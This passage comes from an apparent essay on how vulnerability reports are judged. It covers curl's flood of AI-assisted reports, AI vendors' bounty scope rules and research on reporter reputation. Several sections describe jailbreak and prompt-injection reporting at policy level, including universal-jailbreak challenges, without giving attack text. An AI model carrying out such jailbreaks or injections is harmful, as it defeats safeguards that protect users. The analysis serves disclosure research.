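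curl's experience in 2025 was also unusual. HackerOne's figures for the preceding year showed the number of reports rising sharply at curl while staying flat or falling slightly at comparable open-source programs, including Ruby and Rails. Stenberg suspected that the bounty was a large part of the reason but could not explain why curl suffered more than other projects that paid.

### More reports, and better ones

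When curl ended the bounty, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg noted in his weekly letter of February 27 that curl had received only eight reports there in February, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. The team disliked GitHub's system, partly because it had no way to publish invalid reports. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without payments (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

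Reports came back in large numbers, but this time most were good. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April curl was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and that the confirmation rate had recovered to 15 or 16%. Almost every reporter used AI to some degree. Many of the reports that did not identify a vulnerability still identified an ordinary bug.

Ending the payments may have driven away some people who were guessing in the hope of a reward. But AI tools were also improving, which probably explains much of the recovery. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend in an informal poll by Stenberg, and curl's decision to stop paying can't have caused it there.

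The better reports worsened the shortage of time. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). A fabricated report can be quick to dismiss once somebody notices that a function it mentions does not exist, but a detailed and accurate one needs a proper assessment. The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that its members could rest, except from customers with paid support contracts. Everyone else had to wait until August 3, however good their reputation or evidence.

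On September 15, someone at Anthropic sent the curl project a report of a vulnerability found with the company's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open-source code for flaws. The project confirmed the vulnerability within hours, rated it high severity and moved its next release forward by two weeks. If the report had arrived in early July, it would have waited about a month.

The pace rose again in October, to about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24. From October 26, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on its public issue tracker and keep only the more serious ones private. Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that over 90% of recent years' submissions fell below high severity. He hoped outsiders would share the work, and accepted that attackers would have slightly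 longer to exploit minor flaws. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as during the whole bounty program.

This history strengthens the argument that readers lack time, but it also means that filtering would lose more valid reports. In September 2025 curl received three or four reports a week, and fewer than 5% were valid. A filter that missed one valid report in five would have lost about one every seven months. With seven reports a week and 15% valid, as in April 2026, the same filter would lose about one a month. These figures come from ordinary software, and reports of intermittent AI flaws would be harder to sort.

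### Proposals to bar AI-driven reports

In January 2026, while AI slop was still a serious problem at curl, Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners proposed that vendors exclude AI-driven findings (Munro, 2026, *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs*). He complained that automated tools send small teams huge numbers of near-identical reports, so human researchers with important discoveries can't get the teams' attention and may publish their findings or sell them. If vendors would not exclude AI findings, Munro wanted them at least to require reporters to combine similar ones.

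In May 2025, a ban on AI-assisted reports would have seemed to do curl almost no harm, because Stenberg had yet to see a valid one. By October 2026, it would have stopped nearly all reporting. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the past few months and that AI had played some part in every one, so signs of AI use no longer helped to separate good reports from bad. He told people who wanted curl to ignore AI-assisted reports that this "cannot be done", since it would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities.

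The work of Aisle, a security company that uses AI tools, suggests how much curl would have lost. In about a year, its engineers found at least 35 vulnerabilities that curl later published, more than any other group or person has found in curl, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, his blog's archive. Skilled people checked what Aisle's tools produced. Aisle's record is also a good example of the kind of reputation that Goldman argues a reader may rely on.

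Munro's fallback proposal is stronger. A single report that a program fails to check its inputs is more useful than a thousand examples of the same failure, whoever or whatever found them. Combining reports helps less when each describes a different bug. On November 5 Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the team confirmed 5, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, 3 as not bugs and 1 as completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, but very little of it was urgent, and Stenberg said that curl might reconsider taking part if this continued. A team could reasonably review such a batch last, but ignoring the scanner would be riskier, since it had also found September's high-severity vulnerability.

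curl accepts AI-assisted reports but still sets a condition on how people present them. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks reporters to explain the issue briefly in their own voice instead of pasting in long AI-generated text. Stenberg's guide gives the reason: a reporter who can't describe the flaw in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it well enough. This is a more useful test than polish, because it checks the reporter's understanding and takes a maintainer only moments to apply. It may be harder on people who rely on AI because their English is weak, though a few clumsy sentences would be enough to meet it.

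## The view that scope rules and interests decide, not credibility

On this view, vendors believe many of the AI reports they turn down, but reject them because the flaw is out of scope, costly to fix, built into the product or legally awkward. A reporter can therefore explain a flaw clearly, prove that it exists and still get no fix.

An AI company can decline a report without disbelieving it, because it can choose not to act even if the flaw is real. Vendors of ordinary software do this too. In 2018 Microsoft published the two questions it asks about a Windows vulnerability, according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018). They are whether the vulnerability violates a security promise that Microsoft has committed to defending and whether it is severe enough to fix, so neither concerns who reported it.

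A better reputation would do a reporter little good at a vendor that acts on few of the reports it believes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vendor receives 100 sound jailbreak reports from unknown reporters, believes 60 of them and acts on 5% of those, or three reports. If it believed all 100, it would still act on only five. If it still believed only 60 but acted on half of those, it would act on 30.

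### What AI vendors' policies cover

The most thorough evidence on AI vendors' scope rules comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* by Piao, Li and Woods (2025, revised January 2026). They took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories, such as model providers and coding assistants. They then looked for each company's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, on the web and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts.

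The search produced 168 documents. Vendors mentioned AI flaws in 48 of them, and the researchers sorted 422 passages from those 48 policies by theme. To check the method, two of the researchers independently coded 100 of the passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82).

The other 96 vendors, or 36%, had no reporting channel that the researchers could find, not even a security email address. A report to one of these companies may fail before anyone reads it, whoever sends it. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Across the whole sample, 40% of vendors ran a bug bounty, but only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

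Piao and colleagues divided the vendors into three groups:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) tell reporters what to do with at least some AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage AI reports. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight keep AI issues out of their bounties but offer another channel, without rewards. OpenAI was one of these eight, but it has since launched its safety bounty.
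- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) don't address AI flaws in their policies. They may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy does not mention AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) are mostly the 96 with no channel. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports, and one of those, Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary.

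The seven refusing vendors and 46 proactive vendors total 53, more than the 48 that mentioned AI, so the group sizes are approximate.

The researchers also counted how often vendors put each type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
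| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the policies that name that type of flaw, not of reports, so a vendor whose policy accepts prompt injections could still reject most of the reports it receives. The 71% for prompt injection is 10 of 14 policies, from a sample of 264 vendors. The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucinations, but one policy in seven is 14%.

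Vendors tend to accept reports of flaws that let an attacker reach data or property, and to exclude reports of flaws in what a model writes. Self-interest may explain part of this. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept reports of model extraction so consistently because it threatens their own intellectual property. But a stolen model is also easier to define than a harmful answer, so the pattern doesn't prove that vendors put their own interests ahead of users'.

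The excluded flaws are common in public reports of harm. Piao and colleagues matched incidents from a public database of AI failures to vendors in their sample, and 41% of the matched incidents involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the share of misinformation and misses vulnerabilities that vendors fix quietly.

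Eight vendors explained their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the flaws could not be reproduced consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said a patch was impossible. Of these reasons, only inconsistent reproduction gives an analyst reason to doubt that a flaw is real.

Vendors also change the scope of their policies. Piao and colleagues compared archived policies and found 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and 2025. About 38% concerned what vendors accept and 19% what they exclude. The earliest was an exclusion that the travel site Tripadvisor added in December 2018. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. During those seven years, even a credible reporter would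 have found no policy in the sample that explicitly covered the attack.

### "Inherent to product features"

The phrase in the paper's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google defines an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. One of its examples is a social app that lets users check which of their contacts have accounts. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use this to build a huge database of users. Google wouldn't want to remove the feature, but it could cap lookups.

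In context, Google uses the phrase to explain why some flaws need safeguards instead of a conventional fix, and to introduce a program that offered up to $13,337 for reports of such flaws. Piao and colleagues treat it as a reason for declining reports about harmful content, and argue that statements like it suggest vendors are selling products they know they can never fix, at least not directly. That is a harsh reading of Google's sentence, though it fits jailbreaks better. Google excluded jailbreaks under the same rules and, as Piao and colleagues quote it, said that "fully mitigating" them might be infeasible.

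### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft accept

These four vendors all accept reports of attacks that reach other people's data or accounts, but their standing public bounties don't normally pay for jailbreaks.

OpenAI runs separate bounties for security and safety, and its staff can move a report from one to the other. Besides prompt injection, OpenAI accepts safety reports about agents that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information about its models' reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. It may accept other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". To earn the top reward of $7,500, the person reporting the flaw must also recommend clear steps or mitigations, SecurityWeek reported.

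Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through its bug bounty on HackerOne, and merged an older disclosure program into it in May 2026. The policy from that month focuses on Anthropic's infrastructure and code, so it excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to email those to a separate address, but its page on voluntary commitments gives a different address for the same kinds of problem, so a newcomer might not know which to use.

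Anthropic's policy also shows how a vendor can accept a reporter's facts without changing the product. The company may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. If users let Claude Code, its coding agent, edit files without asking, and other software then runs those files, Anthropic holds the users responsible and doesn't consider this a vulnerability.

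Google launched a dedicated AI bounty program in October 2025. The program pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's main products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It also accepts attacks that steal data or model parameters. It excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues because Google considers a bounty the wrong format for content problems. Users can report these through a feature in each product, and Google asks them to include the model and context.

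Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what an attacker can do with it. In its severity classification for AI systems, an injection that steals another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes injections that affect only the attacker. It also excludes flaws in OpenAI's models, which reporters must send to OpenAI, and vulnerability types for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations.

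People can report harmful content through Microsoft's usual security portal by selecting "AI derived harm". Microsoft then decides whether to investigate, based partly on how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available. But its security team cannot accept reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sends people to other reporting tools. Microsoft doesn't give a reason in the classification, but a likely one is that possessing such material is illegal. If so, receiving a report would be legally awkward however reliable the sender is.

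All four companies therefore offer some route for reports about harmful content, and a flaw that earns no bounty may still get fixed. But outsiders know little about what happens to these reports. Piao and colleagues recommend research into which departments receive them.

These rules matter most to people outside the security profession. A parent or teacher who notices a chatbot giving dangerous mental health advice has probably found a content flaw. They may be able to prove it with a saved conversation, but they are unlikely to know what change to the model would prevent it.

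### Why a jailbreak may have no separate fix

A bounty works best when each report leads to a specific repair. In ordinary software, an engineer can often stop an attack by changing a few lines of code. But a language model's behavior comes largely from training. A developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave thousands of rephrasings that still work, and retraining the model to resist them can also change its answers to harmless questions. OpenAI has argued, in a statement quoted by Piao and colleagues, that model security issues suit bounties poorly because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

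This is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, since a vendor could pay for a thousand versions of the same weakness and be little safer afterward. It is a weaker reason to ignore the reports, because many examples together may show where a safeguard is failing.

Google's other reason, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, holds for rude jokes but not for instructions that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have made exceptions for broad jailbreaks. In *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI challenged researchers to find one prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar search for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a safeguard across many requests, in filters the company had not yet released. A vendor can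 respond to a universal jailbreak by strengthening the whole safeguard, and may have time to do so before release.

### Legal threats and safe harbor

Legal risk can stop a report before it reaches the vendor. In September 2015 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought together companies, government bodies and civil society groups to study vulnerability disclosure. One of their working groups surveyed 414 security researchers and 285 technology vendors. According to NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 60% of the researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a vulnerability.

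This figure measures worry, not how often vendors sued or threatened anyone. Even so, 92% of researchers generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, and only 4% typically kept their discoveries to themselves. The working group publicized its surveys through the press, social media and personal networks, and warned that respondents were likely to have dealt with disclosure before. Researchers who had left the field because of a legal threat would probably not have taken part.

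The vendors' survey answers suggest that interests can also work in a reporter's favor. Those with more developed procedures said they had a disclosure policy out of corporate responsibility or because their customers wanted one. Vendors may give these reasons because they are flattering, but customer demand for a policy does give them a commercial motive to handle reports well.

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. In total, about 54 vendors have the clause, or one in five of the whole sample.

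The promises come with conditions. Anthropic, for example, says it will not take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. It also asks reporters to tell nobody about a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but invites reports of them by email, and it is unclear whether its legal promise covers people who test for them.

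### Who interprets the rules

Scope rules can't fully replace judgments of credibility, because analysts still have to decide whether a report meets them. OpenAI requires some reports to show "plausible and material harm". Google's older rules excluded certain errors that did not pose a "compelling attack scenario". A reproducer can show that an attack works, but not how likely criminals are to use it or how many people they would hurt. An analyst who is unsure may accept an experienced reporter's prediction of harm but dismiss the same prediction from a stranger. At the 115 silent vendors, analysts have no written rule about AI flaws to apply.

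Even careful readers can disagree about what a rule means. SecurityWeek reported that Google's AI bounty excludes prompt injections, whereas TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed them among the flaws the bounty covers. Both are partly right, because Google excludes an injection that only changes what the model writes but accepts one that alters a victim's data. Google was trying to end this sort of confusion, and two of its staff admitted that the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear" before.

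Anthropic's staff reached opposite conclusions within a week about whether Johann Rehberger's prompt injection was in scope. The May 2026 policy still doesn't mention prompt injection by name, and a hurried analyst could apply its exclusion of "issues related to model content and responses" to an attack like Rehberger's.

Some scope rules also depend on who the reporter is. OpenAI invites researchers to apply to private campaigns that seek the jailbreaks its public bounty excludes. For the 2025 biology challenge, it asked for people with experience in security, testing AI systems for weaknesses, or chemical or biological risk. The same jailbreak can therefore be in scope only if a selected expert reports it, though there are good reasons to be careful about who tries to extract dangerous biological information from a model.

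A rule that treats all senders alike may be a response to untrustworthy reports. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The freeze shut out good reporters along with bad ones. It was formally a change of scope, but Google made it because it could no longer sort the reports quickly enough.

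The policies that Piao and colleagues studied therefore can't show how much credibility matters. They state the grounds on which a vendor may decline a report, but not how often it uses them or whether it makes exceptions for people it trusts. A company would be unlikely to publish a rule against believing strangers, even if its analysts followed one. To measure the effect of credibility, researchers would need vendors' records of individual decisions, including what the analyst thought of the evidence before closing the report as out of scope.

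Presentation can affect the reward even after a vendor accepts a flaw. For a critical flaw that lets an attacker manipulate a model's responses, Microsoft's Copilot bounty offers $8,000 for a high-quality report, $5,000 for a medium-quality one and $2,000 for a low-quality one. A better report may contain better evidence as well as better writing, so the difference isn't only a reward for presentation.

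## Whether the same report fares better from a reporter with a reputation

Vendors rarely publish their reasons for individual decisions, so researchers who study the effect of reputation have mostly worked from outcomes. The three views differ on what to expect when two people send a vendor the same report, one with a long record of confirmed findings and the other with none. If readers reject sound reports because of who sends them, the newcomer should do worse. People who defend filtering can accept this, but would add that newcomers' reports are usually weaker, so a reader who favors proven reporters will be right more often. If scope and interests decide the outcome, both reports should get the same response.

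Researchers have tested parts of this in ordinary software and in scientific publishing, but apparently not with reports of AI flaws.

### Why acceptance rates can't settle the question

Suppose a vendor accepts 60% of reports from people with good records and 20% of reports from newcomers. For each group, the acceptance rate is

$$P(\text{accept}) = q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

where *q* is the share of the group's reports that are sound, *s* is the probability that an analyst accepts a sound report, and *f* is the probability that an analyst accepts an unsound one.

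Perhaps the analysts never make mistakes, so *s* is 1 and *f* is 0, and a smaller share of newcomers' reports is sound (20% instead of 60%). Or perhaps 60% of both groups' reports are sound, but the analysts reject two out of every three sound reports from newcomers. Either way, the vendor's statistics show acceptance rates of 60% and 20%. The vendor loses nothing in the first case, but in the second it rejects 40 reports of real flaws for every 100 reports from newcomers.

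Both explanations can be true at once. An analyst who knows that reputable reporters are usually right may give them the benefit of the doubt in close cases, which is favorable treatment based on an accurate belief.

Reputation can also help bounty hunters in ways unrelated to how analysts judge their reports. Five of the hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that a good reputation brought invitations to private programs, where they presumably face less competition for the same bugs. Even so, hunters rated reputation the second least important benefit of bug bounties. That would be a little surprising if reputation made a large difference to whether vendors accept reports.

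### Windows bugs

The best-known evidence that reputation predicts success comes from Microsoft. Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2010), in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, studied bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7. These were bugs of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities, and many of the people who reported them worked at Microsoft. The researchers scored each reporter's record at the time of a new report:

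$$\text{reputation} = \frac{\text{earlier bugs the person opened that Microsoft fixed}}{\text{earlier bugs the person opened} + 1}$$

Adding 1 to the denominator prevents people from earning a perfect score with a single report. Someone whose only reported bug was fixed scores 0.5, while someone with 100 fixes out of 100 reports scores 0.99.

The higher a reporter's reputation, the more likely Microsoft was to fix the bug. But the published chart doesn't show its vertical scale, so readers can't tell whether the fix rate rose from, say, 50% to 55% or from 20% to 80%.

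First-time reporters did not fit the trend. The formula gives them a score of 0, the same as someone who has opened 20 bugs and had none fixed, yet they did better than people with poor records. A sensible reader would treat them this way, since having no record is no reason to expect worse than average.

People with good records may write better reports, but reputation in this formula consists of Microsoft's own past decisions, so someone whom engineers had favored for years would also have a high score. A low score doesn't prove that a person's reports were wrong, because Microsoft may leave a real bug unfixed if it is minor or expensive to fix.

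Other results suggest that personal relationships mattered too. Microsoft was more likely to fix a bug when the people handling it were on the same team and worked near each other. Working nearby makes a bug easier to explain, though it has no bearing on whether the bug is real. Guo and colleagues also surveyed 358 Microsoft employees who had worked on Windows bugs, and some mentioned the reporter's seniority and interpersonal skills as influences.

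### A contrary result from open-source projects

Bhattacharya and Neamtiu (2011), in *Bug-fix Time Prediction Models*, looked for the same pattern in 512,474 bug reports from five open-source products and concluded that it wasn't there. They used what appears to be the same formula and calculated how strongly a reporter's reputation correlated with two outcomes:

| Product | Reports | Correlation with percentage of bugs fixed | Correlation with average time to fix |
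|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 306,296 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Firefox | 129,053 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chrome | 49,964 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| SeaMonkey | 19,885 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Thunderbird | 7,276 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Even Chrome's correlation of 0.15 would account for only about 2% of the variation in the percentage of bugs fixed. Bhattacharya and Neamtiu inferred that open-source developers give every bug equal attention, whoever reports it.

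However, the two papers probably don't measure the same thing. Bhattacharya and Neamtiu describe their outcome as the percentage of a person's reported bugs that developers eventually fixed. Guo's formula for reputation gives almost the same number: someone with 50 fixes out of 100 reports has a reputation of 0.495 and a fix rate of 0.50. If the researchers had calculated both figures from the same reports, the correlation should have been close to 1, so a result of 0.02 suggests that at least one figure means something else.

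Bhattacharya and Neamtiu give two clues about how they might have measured reputation. Their introduction describes a reputable reporter as someone who has succeeded in fixing bugs that they reported. If only bugs the reporter personally fixed counted, a user who reported 100 real bugs and left the repairs to others would have a reputation of 0. In their charts, the percentage of bugs fixed runs only up to 0.6% for Chrome and Eclipse and 8% for Firefox. These figures are far too low to be the share of a typical person's reports that developers fixed. They look more like each person's share of all the bugs fixed in the project, which would depend mainly on how many bugs that person reported.

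The results for speed are also less clear than the paper's conclusion that reputation has no influence. In Eclipse, which supplied 60% of the reports, the correlation between reputation and time to fix was 0.48, so bugs from people with higher reputations tended to take longer to fix. Perhaps experienced reporters find harder bugs. These results don't refute what Guo and colleagues found at Microsoft, and they are only weak evidence that open-source projects ignore reputation.

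Evidence from another open-source project, CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language, suggests the opposite. According to *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Handling Times in CPython* (2024), the reporter's identity alone predicts fairly well how long a vulnerability will take to fix. The reason is unknown. Developers may respond faster to people they trust, or some reporters may send better instructions for reproducing the problem. Python's disclosure policy didn't ask for such instructions at the time, so reporters who knew to include them may have had an advantage.

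### Matched pairs of vulnerability reports

The closest thing to a comparison of identical vulnerability reports uses data from HackerOne. Zheng and colleagues used software to score how similar in meaning any two of 9,942 published reports were, with a maximum score of 1. After dropping duplicates, they had 259 pairs that scored at least 0.8, concerned the same type of weakness and had different outcomes.

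They then ranked the outcomes from best to worst as resolved, informative, not applicable and spam, and checked which reporter had more HackerOne reputation points. In 155 pairs, or 60%, the reporter with more points got the better outcome. In 66 pairs the reporter with fewer points did, and in 38 the two had equal scores. Excluding ties, the reporter with more points did better in 70% of pairs.

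That is a large difference, but the paper does not give the average gap in reputation. A reporter one point ahead counts the same as one thousands of points ahead. In the only example that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, the scores were 8,342 and 44.

Both reporters in that example had found clickjacking, a weakness that lets a hostile web page trick people into clicking on something they can't see, and they demonstrated it in nearly the same way. Palo Alto Software accepted the high scorer's report and fixed the problem in one of its applications. Kubernetes, an open-source project, closed the low scorer's report about its website as "informative" because a hidden click there could not change anything sensitive. Both vendors may have been right, since a hidden click can do more damage in an application that holds people's data than on a site they mostly read. The different outcomes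 may therefore have had nothing to do with who sent the reports.

Zheng and colleagues took the reputation scores from reporters' public profiles, which apparently show the score at the time of data collection, not when the analyst read the report. The score therefore includes the effect of the report's outcome. Suppose two newcomers, each with 100 points, send similar reports, and the vendor accepts one and closes the other as not applicable. Under HackerOne's rules they now have 107 and 95 points. A researcher who looks them up later will count this as a case of the more reputable reporter doing better, although neither had any reputation when the vendor decided. Zheng and colleagues also counted missing scores as 0, which puts everyone without a score at the bottom.

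Published reports are also an unusual sample, and we don't know how vendors and reporters choose which rejected reports to publish. If vendors publish bad reports from strangers as a warning to others but quietly close bad reports from regular contributors, reputation will seem to matter more than it does. It will seem to matter less than it does if well-known reporters are more willing than others to publish their rejected reports in protest.

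In a second test, Zheng and colleagues trained a language model to predict from a report's text whether the vendor had accepted it, then looked at the reports the model classed as invalid. Vendors had accepted 59% of these when the reporter's reputation was above the median and 31% when it was below. The researchers took this as a sign that reviewers are more lenient toward reporters with high reputations.

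A simpler explanation is that vendors accept more reports from reputable people to begin with. The error rates in the paper imply that vendors had accepted about 93% of reports from the high-reputation group and 79% from the low-reputation group. Suppose a model judged 1,000 reports from each group and rejected 4.5% of the accepted reports and 39% of the others, no matter who sent them. These are roughly the averages of the actual model's rates for the two groups. In the high-reputation group, it would reject about 42 accepted reports and 27 others, so vendors would have accepted about 60% of the reports it rejected. In the low-reputation group, it would reject about 36 accepted reports and 82 others, so vendors would have accepted about 30%. That is almost exactly the gap that Zheng and colleagues found. Their second test therefore shows that vendors accept more reports from reputable people,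 but it doesn't show why.

### One manuscript under two names

A randomized experiment can avoid these problems by changing only the name on the work. Research on bug reports lacks such a test, but Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran one with a finance paper in *Nobel and novice*. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations. Both worked at the same institute, and naming either as an author was accurate.

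A finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reviews. Some reviewers saw Smith's name as the corresponding author, some saw Inoua's and some saw no name. In the cleanest comparison, the name appeared on the manuscript but not in the invitation, so it could not affect who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
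|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw the name of Inoua, an unknown author, were almost three times as likely to recommend rejection as those who saw the name of Smith, a famous one. Compared with having no name on the paper, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by 17.

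The name also affected whether people agreed to review the paper. Among researchers who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation were also more lenient than those who saw it only on the manuscript. Among these more lenient reviewers, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was not statistically significant. Triage analysts usually have less freedom to choose what they review, so newcomers to a bug bounty may not benefit from this self-selection.

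The experiment used a single paper and an unusually famous author, so the effect of an ordinary good reputation is probably much smaller. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews roughly 18 randomized studies of hiding authors' names and describes this experiment's effect as extreme. Together, the studies leave little doubt that names change reviewers' judgments. But Boudreau argues that they can't show whether reviewers favor famous people unfairly or make a reasonable guess about quality, which nobody can observe directly when a paper is new.

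Some of the reviewers' answers are hard to explain as reasonable guesses. Those who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the paper's organization and to its figures and tables, which they could judge without knowing the author's reputation. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name were less likely than those who saw no name to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although the data and conclusions were the same.

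Boudreau describes two experiments in which showing reviewers the authors' names didn't make their reviews more accurate, as it should have if names helped them guess quality. In the first, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found about two of the errors on average, whether or not they knew who had written the paper. In the second, Pleskac and colleagues (2025) had reviewers score 530 conference abstracts, each both with and without the authors' names. Senior authors got higher scores when their names were visible, but the scores given with names were no better at predicting which abstracts would later become published papers.

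### Names on code

An analyst with a working reproducer can check a vulnerability report in a way that a reviewer can't check most scientific papers. The closest experiment in software suggests that being able to check might make a difference. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six patches (small changes to a program that fix a bug). The researchers labeled each patch as the work of either a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a more junior one paid $40. The students could browse the whole program and run its tests.

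Eye tracking showed that students distributed their attention differently depending on the label, but the label made no significant difference to their performance or to whether they accepted the patch. In a survey afterward, they did not report being influenced by the author's experience.

With only 37 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students who know they are in a study may also be more careful than an analyst with a long queue. The paper also includes passages describing a different experiment, on AI coding assistants, which is a reason to be cautious about its details.

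Running a larger test inside a company is difficult because colleagues recognize each other's work. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021) hid authors' names during 5,217 code reviews by 300 professional engineers at one company, but the reviewers could often guess who had written the code. Vulnerability reports from strangers would be easier to disguise, since the analyst wouldn't recognize the writer's style.

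### What each view can claim

People who think that vendors miss sound reports can point to Huber's experiment, in which changing the name on a piece of work changed experts' judgments of it. This is much better evidence than the stories of Khalil Shreateh or the Thompsons, because the researchers varied only the name. But people who hold this view still have to show that the name matters when the reader can reproduce the problem. The HackerOne pairs are too loosely matched to show this, and the students in Yabesi's experiment did not reject more patches from junior developers.

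A reporter's record helped predict whether Microsoft would fix a Windows bug, which supports using records to decide what to read first. But newcomers did better than people with bad records, so the result doesn't support treating the two groups alike. Node.js's rule, which still lets newcomers make contact through Slack, fits this result fairly well. The evidence for relying on reputation after reading a report is weaker. In the two peer review experiments that measured accuracy, knowing the author's name didn't help reviewers who had already read the work.

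The clickjacking example supports those who emphasize scope and interests, since two vendors could reasonably reach different decisions about nearly identical reports without doubting either reporter. They can also argue that "fixed" is a poor measure of belief, because Microsoft's engineers had limited time and their own priorities. But their view can't explain Huber's results. The reviewers had nothing to fix, and because their reviews were anonymous, they had nothing to gain by pleasing a Nobel laureate. Reputation can therefore change a judgment even when the reader has no obvious stake in the outcome.

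For AI flaws, the effect of reputation probably depends on how easily an analyst can check the report. If a prompt injection works on every attempt, the analyst can see it happen, much as the students could run the tests. A report that a chatbot occasionally gives dangerous advice is harder to check, more like Smith and Inoua's manuscript, so the reporter's name is likely to matter more.

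## Whether a well-written report is still more likely to be right

An analyst who has never heard of the reporter can still judge a report by how well it is written. This used to work reasonably well. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that clear, coherent reports often came with careful analysis and reproducible findings.

### Why good writing carried information

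A detailed report used to take time to write, and that time was better spent by people who had found a real vulnerability. Suppose a bounty pays $500. Someone with a real vulnerability has a 60% chance of being paid, so a report is worth $300 to them on average. Someone who is guessing has a 2% chance, so it is worth $10. If a good report takes $100 worth of time to write, only the first person will write one. If AI can write it for $1, both will send one, and the guesser can send one to every project that offers a bounty.

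Writing a good report also used to require knowledge. A reporter usually couldn't describe which function failed, on what input and with what result without having seen it fail. A language model can fill in plausible details whether or not anything failed.

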